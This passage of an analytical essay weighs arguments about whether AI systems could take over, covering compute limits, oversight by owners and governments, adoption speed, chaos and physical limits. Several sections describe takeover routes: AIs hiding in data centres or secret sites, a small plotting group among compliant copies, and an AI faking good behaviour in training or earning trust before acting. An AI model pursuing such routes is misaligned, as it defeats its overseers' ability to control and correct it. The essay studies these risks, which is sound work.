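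That answer works only if the AIs take the same side. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky describes a hopeful future in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today. His calculation estimates how many AIs there could be, but whether they would protect people or threaten them depends on what they want, a question he sets aside in the post. He has said that he would be extremely nervous if the only thing protecting humanity were that hostile AIs could not agree with each other. That seems fair, but a balance would be much safer if many of the AIs were on people's side.

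### Whether owners and governments would stop them

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A few companies could therefore cut off computing power to most of the world's AIs if they knew they needed to.

Karnofsky replies that the AIs could hide, perhaps underground, and that a fairly modest property could hold a huge population of them. His own figure for the computing power each copy needs makes this difficult. Running 317 million copies at once would take about 32 million H100s working at their peak, and Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million. OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so the full population would need around 35 gigawatts, or eighteen times what OpenAI had.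 A hidden one-megawatt site could hold about 9,000 copies at best, which could make a formidable criminal organisation but would not rival the human population.

AIs hiding inside a company's data centre would face a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A company with customers waiting would probably notice if a large part of its capacity stopped doing useful work.

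The AIs could get around this if most of them kept doing their jobs openly and only a small group plotted. A large population would also be easier to hide if each copy used less electricity. If electricity use fell as fast as prices have, the same one-megawatt site could run about 1.5 million copies two years later. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because prices can fall for reasons that save no electricity, such as cheaper chips. Still, the objection that a large population could not hide is much stronger for AI that arrives soon than for AI that arrives after years of efficiency gains.

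Governments would be watching too. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Chips have since become cheaper, but a project anywhere near that size would interest every intelligence agency and might well need government funding. The government would then have a reason to inspect the servers and the ability to do it.

State involvement could also make things worse. If the United States and China each feared that the other would develop advanced AI first, they might move their AI research to fortified sites with their own power supply, staffed by people trained to distrust outsiders. Such sites would closely resemble the headquarters Karnofsky describes, and the AIs would not have needed to trick anyone into building them. A government that was falling behind would be reluctant to spend time on safety checks, and might even attack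 its rival's site. Government attention would therefore protect people mainly if governments were willing to stop their own projects as well as their enemies'.

### Ordinary abilities and ordinary needs

Most arguments against omnipotence show that some task is impossible for any mind, however intelligent. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario only need to do things people already do, such as writing software, starting companies, bribing officials and building drones. A limit that applies equally to humans and AIs doesn't stop the larger side from winning, so his position holds even if everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence is wrong.

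But human-level AIs would still depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares can suppose that a superintelligence would invent a substitute for a chip factory, while Karnofsky's AIs would need the factory itself, or power over the people who run it. Every copy would stop if its electricity or spare parts ran out. The AIs would be in a much better position if people had already put them in charge of many robots, weapons and company decisions. Karnofsky expects people to do this anyway, because it will be profitable.

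## The view that power does not follow from capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that an AI system gains power over anything important only if people let it, and that people have many chances to refuse and mostly will. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and later wrote a guide to it in their newsletter. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to redefine most work over several decades.

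### Where human power comes from

People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, who could not have altered the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from knowledge, tools and technology. They therefore reject the familiar picture that ranks species on one scale of intelligence and puts AI far above humans. Two other computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, make a similar point about individuals in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more science to build on, not because he was smarter.

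Among living people, too, the cleverest are rarely the most powerful. Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that physicists do not run the world. A president has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and do what it asks. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

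These examples show that intelligence brings little power without tools and cooperation, but not that an AI would have to start without tools. A model trained on much of what people have written already has the science that Archimedes lacked, though it has no factories or legal authority. Patel himself concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. A reader of his essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate to pursue their goals, and that people might not be able to stop them. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger against a lone brilliant schemer than against Karnofsky's population of AIs.

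In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that many of these fears treat intelligence as "a miraculous elixir with the power to solve any problem". He does not doubt that machines can think, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* he treats AI as proof that knowledge and reason need no soul or special brain tissue. But he denies that intelligence is a single scale that leads up to the ability to attain any goal, and he considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed "human-level intelligence". On this view, a system that can find flaws in web browsers may not know how to settle a dockers' strike.

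Pinker's argument works well against the omnipotence claim but less well against the takeover claim. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that intelligence is not one quantity, and Karnofsky's scenario requires only that AIs have the mix of skills people have. AI has also become more general than Pinker's objection might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" in computing, on which each new method lets a computer do more tasks with less programming. Developers can now use large language models to build a translation program with very little effort.

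### The step from capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control to AI as a chain with two steps:

$$\text{capability} \longrightarrow \text{power} \longrightarrow \text{loss of control}$$

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who want to stay in control must therefore either keep capable systems from gaining power or keep powerful systems from turning against them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust alignment to hold, and would instead stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Kapoor argues that even capable systems cannot wield power in the world without human and institutional choices, according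 to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with him.

Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. An AI that orders supplies for a hospital might be allowed to read stock levels and spend up to a daily limit, but not to open patient records or change the payroll. A circuit breaker would halt its orders if they suddenly tripled, and staff could cancel any order before the supplier shipped it. These controls don't require the AI to have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear reactors already work in a similar way, with automated tools handling whatever happens too fast for people, who keep overall control.

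These protections depend on the AI staying within its permissions, and AI agents have already got into systems they had no permission to access. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this calls for better security, which AI can help provide. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to search open-source software for flaws.

They also argue that people will have plenty of time to build protections, because a new AI method has to pass through four stages before it changes society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage and list causes of delay and ways to measure progress.

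| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether it helps professionals | A model that usually works may not be reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Users need time to learn; mistakes may be dangerous |
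| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The second stage is slower when mistakes do harm, as with self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Car companies used a similar loop. Better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for the next version. This took them over two decades because they could not let early versions crash as often as AlphaZero lost games.

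A product can also fail in real use. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that information is little help when the doctor has not yet noticed the illness.

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, then hire and train workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. In an example O'Reilly quotes, developers would one day generate software on the spot for each client, but this change would probably take decades however fast AI improves.

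Such delays would limit an AI that needed people to install its machines, but they would only postpone the danger. A country might take 30 years to connect its power stations to AI and then be just as exposed as one that took three. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that AI is not continuous with past technologies just because its effects arrive gradually. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a person could accept one and doubt the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Slow adoption would give people more time to test that claim, but it is not evidence for it.

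### Planning in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would be much better than people at planning a long campaign, even if it had the access it needed. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term goals, such as raising a country's output over a generation. Engineers can test a bridge design before anybody builds it, but nobody can properly judge a national strategy until years after a country adopts it. Societies are also hard to predict, so a better forecaster's advantage shrinks as the plan gets longer.

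Barak and Edelman add that the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both would have excellent engineers, so the all-AI company would win only if its chief executive were much better at strategy. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that it would be.

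As support they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later careers:

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
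| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scores. But in the same table, chief executives of larger companies scored higher, so the benefit of a higher score had not run out. The scores also come from a narrow human range, so they can't show how well a mind far outside that range would run a company.

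Barak and Edelman give a further reason to expect AI to do best at short tasks, which concerns reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding success. If each step of a task carries a probability *p* of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after *H* steps is

$$(1-p)^{H}.$$

With a 5% risk of failure at each step, a system reaches the reward in about 60% of ten-step attempts but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. This argument is much weaker now than when they wrote their essay, in the time of GPT-3. Reinforcement learning had then worked mainly in games, but developers now use it to train models that can work on software for hours. Still, a takeover might take months or years, and a system could not practise it repeatedly from the start, as a chess program can practise chess.

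A bigger weakness is that an AI might not need a long plan. It could pursue a distant goal by taking whatever opportunity came up each week, as successful politicians often do. Noise would then spoil its forecasts without stopping its progress. People might also be unable to rely on their own AI tools. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* points out that an AI with a hidden long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, to keep training from changing that goal. People might then mistake it for one of the harmless short-term systems they relied on.

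Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. They replied that he had missed their point, because human ability depends on tools and training and can improve along with AI.

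The prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. People often give to charity freely, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute it. An AI seeking power might not need that kind of persuasion. It could offer people good wages for work that seemed harmless, and they would not be acting against their interests as they understood them.

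### How quickly AI is spreading

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. AI as Normal Technology reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people take years to change how they work, even when companies can make a tool available to everyone at once.

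People can also use AI more without giving it much authority. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that count included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

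People who think AI is spreading unusually fast compare it with the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. Both points are fair, but low cost is also a reason to expect AI to keep spreading faster than computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how much work firms have since given to AI agents.

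Change inside the companies that build AI could also be much faster than averages across the economy suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI development already relies heavily on AI, but they expect that reliance to keep growing gradually.

AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals. Their staff know the models well, they can test code before using it, and no regulator has to approve each change. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, and still underestimate how soon AI companies, which have the most capable systems, will hand over work to them.

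Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, because they place so many of the limits outside the system. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. According to the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment. Today's models operate ordinary programs well but fail at most long professional tasks, so whether they meet his condition depends on what one expects of an assistant.

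Slow diffusion could also make defence harder. A water company may need years to buy and approve AI security tools, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage the spread of AI, partly for this reason, but if institutions adopt it as slowly as they expect, many defenders will probably get these tools after attackers have begun using AI.

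### Whether owners would hand over power

Critics reply that owners may give AI power willingly, and quickly. Part of this argument comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who reject having a person approve every AI decision because the person would become a rubber stamp or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They also describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish. A board whose competitor had replaced most of its managers with AI would feel pressure to do the same, even if every director preferred to keep people in charge.

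They answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect those risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Regulation can strengthen the check. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new circuit breakers.

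Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, though four companies, including Tesla, are too few to establish that. This check on unsafe companies is also unusually effective for cars, because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. They concede that social media went differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms do, competition pushed companies towards riskier designs, and regulators were slow to act.

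The check is also much better at stopping unreliable AI than reliable AI. An AI that makes obvious mistakes will lose its owner's trust, but one that performs well for five years will receive more and more authority, whatever it would do once people could no longer remove it. Karnofsky's AIs would gain their authority this way. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AIs to look for deception, and add safeguards outside the model. That is a reasonable research programme, but their position then depends on detecting bad intentions, or on keeping strong limits on a system even when its behaviour has given nobody a reason to want them.

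Market pressure works only on an owner who suffers from a failure and survives to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the eventual bankruptcy of a very large company would be little consolation if a failure of its AI had already "taken down civilization". They see this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Yet armed forces would give an AI the most direct means of coercion, and a government that feared losing a war might hand over control long before it had finished testing.

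## What physics and computation put out of reach

Some limits apply to any mind, however intelligent, while others reflect only the current state of technology. No AI could send a signal faster than light, but a chip that does the same work on a thousandth of the electricity is just something nobody has built yet. The omnipotence claim covers only outcomes that physics permits, so only a physically possible outcome that no mind could deliberately bring about would count against it.

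AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show when an AI could outperform people. No AI can beat a careful human player at noughts and crosses, but one can play chess much better than any person. In pinball, neither a person nor a superintelligence could plan a shot that bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. An AI might therefore have little advantage at a task because people already do it perfectly, or because nobody could ever do it well.

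### How small errors grow

In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that exact knowledge might allow exact predictions, but approximate knowledge often doesn't allow even approximate ones, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems.

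Suppose that a measurement has an initial error δ, that errors grow at a rate λ, and that a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time *T* such that δe^(λT) = Δ, which gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

A measurement a thousand times more precise extends that forecast time by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Extending it by the same amount again requires another thousandfold improvement in precision, or a millionfold in total.

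Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. A ball that arrives slightly off its intended line hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error is at least five times larger. The formula then gives:

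| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| A million times smaller (the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Nobody can do much better than the last row, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed and direction less certain. The laws of physics allow a ball to bounce between the disks fifty times, but no mind could launch it precisely enough to ensure that it did.

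The same arithmetic may apply to people. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. A brain scan a thousand times more precise would add less than seven seconds to a forecast of exactly what those neurons would do. Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than some writers suppose, because it couldn't try out arguments on a perfect copy of someone until one worked. They admit nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

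Manipulation rarely requires that much precision, though. A supermarket can't predict what any one customer will be thinking on Saturday afternoon, but it can predict roughly how much milk it will sell. Many chaotic systems also have predictable averages, but in some the averages change unpredictably too.

Chaos rules out stories in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events from one small action. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No mind could plan this chain in advance, because it would pass through too many unpredictable events.

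### Whether the weather limit is two weeks

Weather is the standard example of chaos, and meteorologists have long thought that useful forecasts can't extend much beyond two weeks. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested a limit of about two weeks.

In the real atmosphere, the limit may be even stricter than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists call this faster growth of smaller errors the butterfly effect. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to a forecast, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never reach eight days, however precise the measurements became.

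Machine-learning models have put the two-week limit in doubt. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, on past weather. They ran a forecast from the best available record of the atmosphere at a given moment, compared it with the real outcome, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated these steps hundreds of times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

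Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather still beat ordinary ones until about day 30, which is some evidence that the method did more than force GraphCast to reproduce the answer. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% on day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so some of the adjustments must have been making up for GraphCast's own faults.

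*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) confirmed that errors in the starting state are hard to separate from errors in the model. Adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting state improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%.

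A different objection is that these models may be less chaotic than the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The researchers also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it "predicted" the past for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing destroy the information.

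A long forecast in such a model might therefore reflect the model's smoothness. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another GraphCast run, so small errors may affect large weather patterns less than people thought. The dispute is unresolved. Even if they are right, the limit would be about a month, so an AI still couldn't plan around the weather on a particular day next year.

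Weather forecasting also gives a reason to be careful with impossibility arguments. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. It may have been right for that method, but AI models use a different one.

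### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concedes that professional pinball players can get around the limit. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper, and repeat, mostly avoiding the disks. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this refuted his argument. One quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

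A player who can correct the ball's path needs to predict only as far as the next correction. The formula for *T* then gives the longest safe gap between corrections rather than the limit of useful planning. If a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, the error after two bounces is about 2.5 mm. A magnet that could shift the ball that far every two bounces could keep it between the disks indefinitely. More frequent corrections would allow weaker pushes and less accurate forecasts. Engineers use fast feedback of this kind to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

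Chaos can even help someone steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) tests this on chaotic equations whose solutions trace the shape of a butterfly's two wings. Small, well-timed pushes kept the solution on one wing. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, then applied the method to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, a program made a one-hour forecast and chose where to remove water vapour from the air near the sea. The simulated storm weakened in every test except the one with the smallest interventions. The best places to intervene were about 250 km from the storm's centre.

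Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real storm. Their program had accurate readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km. It also had to cut evaporation by a quarter to a half over patches of sea up to about 1,000 square kilometres in area, and move the patches as the storm changed. The United States spent two decades trying to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them, with no robust effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

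Steering therefore replaces a limit on thinking with a need for sensors and actuators. That helps a government with ships and aircraft, but is much less useful to an AI that has neither. Steering also requires constant contact, because a chaotic system soon stops following a controller that loses contact with it, as commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* point out. One commenter adds that opponents who can react faster could cancel an AI's influence with much less intelligence, or make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers.

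Distance would sometimes give those opponents an advantage. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world, so an AI on the far side of the planet would need at least 133 milliseconds to receive a reading and send back an instruction. That delay would be too long for catching a falling glass, though not for running a business.

### Problems that take too long to solve

Computation also has limits. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route through several towns and back home. With 25 towns, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes. A well-known method that builds long routes out of shorter ones needs only about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, but with 100 towns even that method needs about 10³⁴ steps.

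This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, extra computing power helps little in the worst cases. When each additional item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

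These results are about solving every case perfectly, which people seldom need to do. Mathematicians have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of places, because real maps have patterns that a good program can exploit. When the exact answer is out of reach, a program can often find a route that is only a few per cent longer, which would be good enough for a delivery company or an AI moving supplies. Chemists also approximate when they simulate molecules, because the computation needed for an exact answer grows in a similar way.

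For some problems, even a rough answer is hard to find. One example is finding the largest group of people in a city who all know one another. Unless fast methods exist for all the problems above, no fast method can guarantee a roughly correct answer to this one in every case. Rough answers also don't help with breaking codes, because a key with one wrong digit does not work.

Other results in computer science limit what any program can work out at all. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, explains why this would not prevent an AI from improving itself. The AI would need to understand only the programs it was working on, and it could try something else whenever it got stuck. The same limit means that people checking whether an AI is safe can never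 have a perfect test that works on every program, so they would have to use designs simple enough to check.

### Energy and heat

Computers also have to obey the laws of thermodynamics. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to leave the machine as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that each erasure therefore costs at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

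at room temperature, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* now stands for temperature. Cooling the computer lowers the cost, but a refrigerator on Earth would use at least as much energy as it saved.

Landauer's bound allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second from one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures for each addition or multiplication, which lowers the limit to 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations a second. It puts chips in March 2025 at around 10¹³ operations per joule, or 10²² a second from a gigawatt, so the limit is about 3.5 million times higher. Whole data centres are less efficient than the chips alone. Dividing the peak speed of OpenAI's chips by the power its data centres drew at the end of 2025 gives about a tenth as many operations per joule as Forethought's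 figure for chips.

If a human-level AI needs as much computing power as Karnofsky's figure suggests, a gigawatt could run about 9 million copies at OpenAI's efficiency and 350 trillion at Landauer's bound. The bound is a real limit, but a thousandth of those 350 trillion copies would still greatly outnumber humanity.

Energy limits put some calculations permanently out of reach. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if a computer could test each value by erasing a single bit, testing them all would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years. An AI would instead have to look for a weakness in the cipher, steal the key or trick someone who had it. Police trying to read an AI's encrypted messages would face the same limit.

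Landauer's bound applies only when a computer erases information, so a machine that kept every intermediate result and could run its calculation backwards might use less energy. Nobody has built such a machine at a useful scale.

### How much further AI could improve

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, tries to estimate how far AI could progress before reaching effective physical limits. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts a better program or chip as more computing power.

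| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁵) | Compares the training of a future model with a human lifetime of learning, then adds an allowance for the brain's own inefficiency |
| Chip technology | About 200-fold with present designs, about 10⁶-fold near Landauer's bound | Uses Epoch AI's estimate for present designs, then the energy calculation above |
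| Chip production | 10⁵-fold on Earth, a further 10⁹-fold with all the Sun's energy | Raises AI's share of electricity a hundredfold and total energy supply 3,000-fold |

Multiplied together, these come to 10²³ using only energy captured on Earth, or 10³² using all of the Sun's.

The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought estimates that human learning uses 10²⁴ operations and assumes that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, a gap of 10⁵. But the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used 1/200 of the operations Forethought assumed for GPT-6. If a run of that size could produce a system as able as a person, the gap would be about 500-fold instead of 100,000-fold. Forethought then multiplies its gap by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not make human learning as efficient as it could be, but this factor is closer to a guess than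 a measurement.

The chip production estimate is more solid but harder to picture. If it refers to all the energy people use, about 19 terawatts, then 3,000 times that would be roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Panels on that scale would compete with farms and forests for light, and an AI that built them against people's wishes would already have taken control.

Forethought calls its work a rough research note and deliberately leaves out human constraints such as regulation. It also says that progress could slow long before it reached physical limits. The estimates show how far away those limits are, but not how fast AI could approach them or what it could do with the extra computing power. In some areas, more computing power would achieve very little. For example, a trillion times more wouldn't extend the pinball forecast by even one bounce, because the forecast depends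 on how precisely someone can place the ball.

### Room above humans

Many of Heninger and Johnson's critics accept their physics but argue that it has little bearing on conflict with AI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, with trillions of robot bodies. In the commenter's view, this AI couldn't predict whether it would rain in Paris a year from now, but no government could compete with it.

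*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that chaos doesn't rule out ambitious plans. People reached the Moon by relying on the parts of the world that behave regularly, such as the orbits of planets. Chaos would therefore limit a superintelligence to roughly human achievements only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities. The steady progress of science suggests that they haven't, though it doesn't show how many remain to be found in politics or war.

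AI Impacts takes a similar view, although it published the original argument. It thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people with AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence. It agrees with them that extra intelligence helps less when events are chaotic, but notes that people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. It offers another explanation for the Swedish test scores. If running a large company takes charm as well as intelligence, companies might pass over the smartest candidates even though intelligence is useful.

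These limits refute the omnipotence claim, because there are physically possible outcomes that no mind could arrange. They leave the takeover claim open, because governments face the same limits. But chaos makes a long secret plan riskier, because an AI couldn't work out every step in advance. It would have to keep watching events and sending new instructions, and each message or payment would give somebody a chance to notice.

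## How far reasoning can replace experiment

The laws of physics don't rule out an AI overpowering its opponents by inventing something they don't have. Inventors usually need many trials, which take time, equipment and often other people's help. A superintelligence that could work out nearly everything by reasoning would avoid most of those delays, but people would have more time to respond if it needed about as many trials as human engineers do.

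### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a bold claim for pure reasoning. People in a world where Einsteins are common receive a series of pictures from another universe, ten years apart, and need only three to form a good theory of how things move there. Yudkowsky then writes that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not be the leading theory, but it would be "under direct consideration".

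Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, each bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore be enough to pick out one theory from a million, and the first picture in the story has about four million bits. A few pictures could easily hold enough information to identify a theory, if it were the right kind.

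titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that it is the wrong kind. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. It gives the odds between two theories, A and B, after someone has seen data D:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction compares how strongly each theory predicted the data. If both theories predict the pictures equally well, the fraction equals 1, and seeing the pictures doesn't change the odds, however clever the viewer is.

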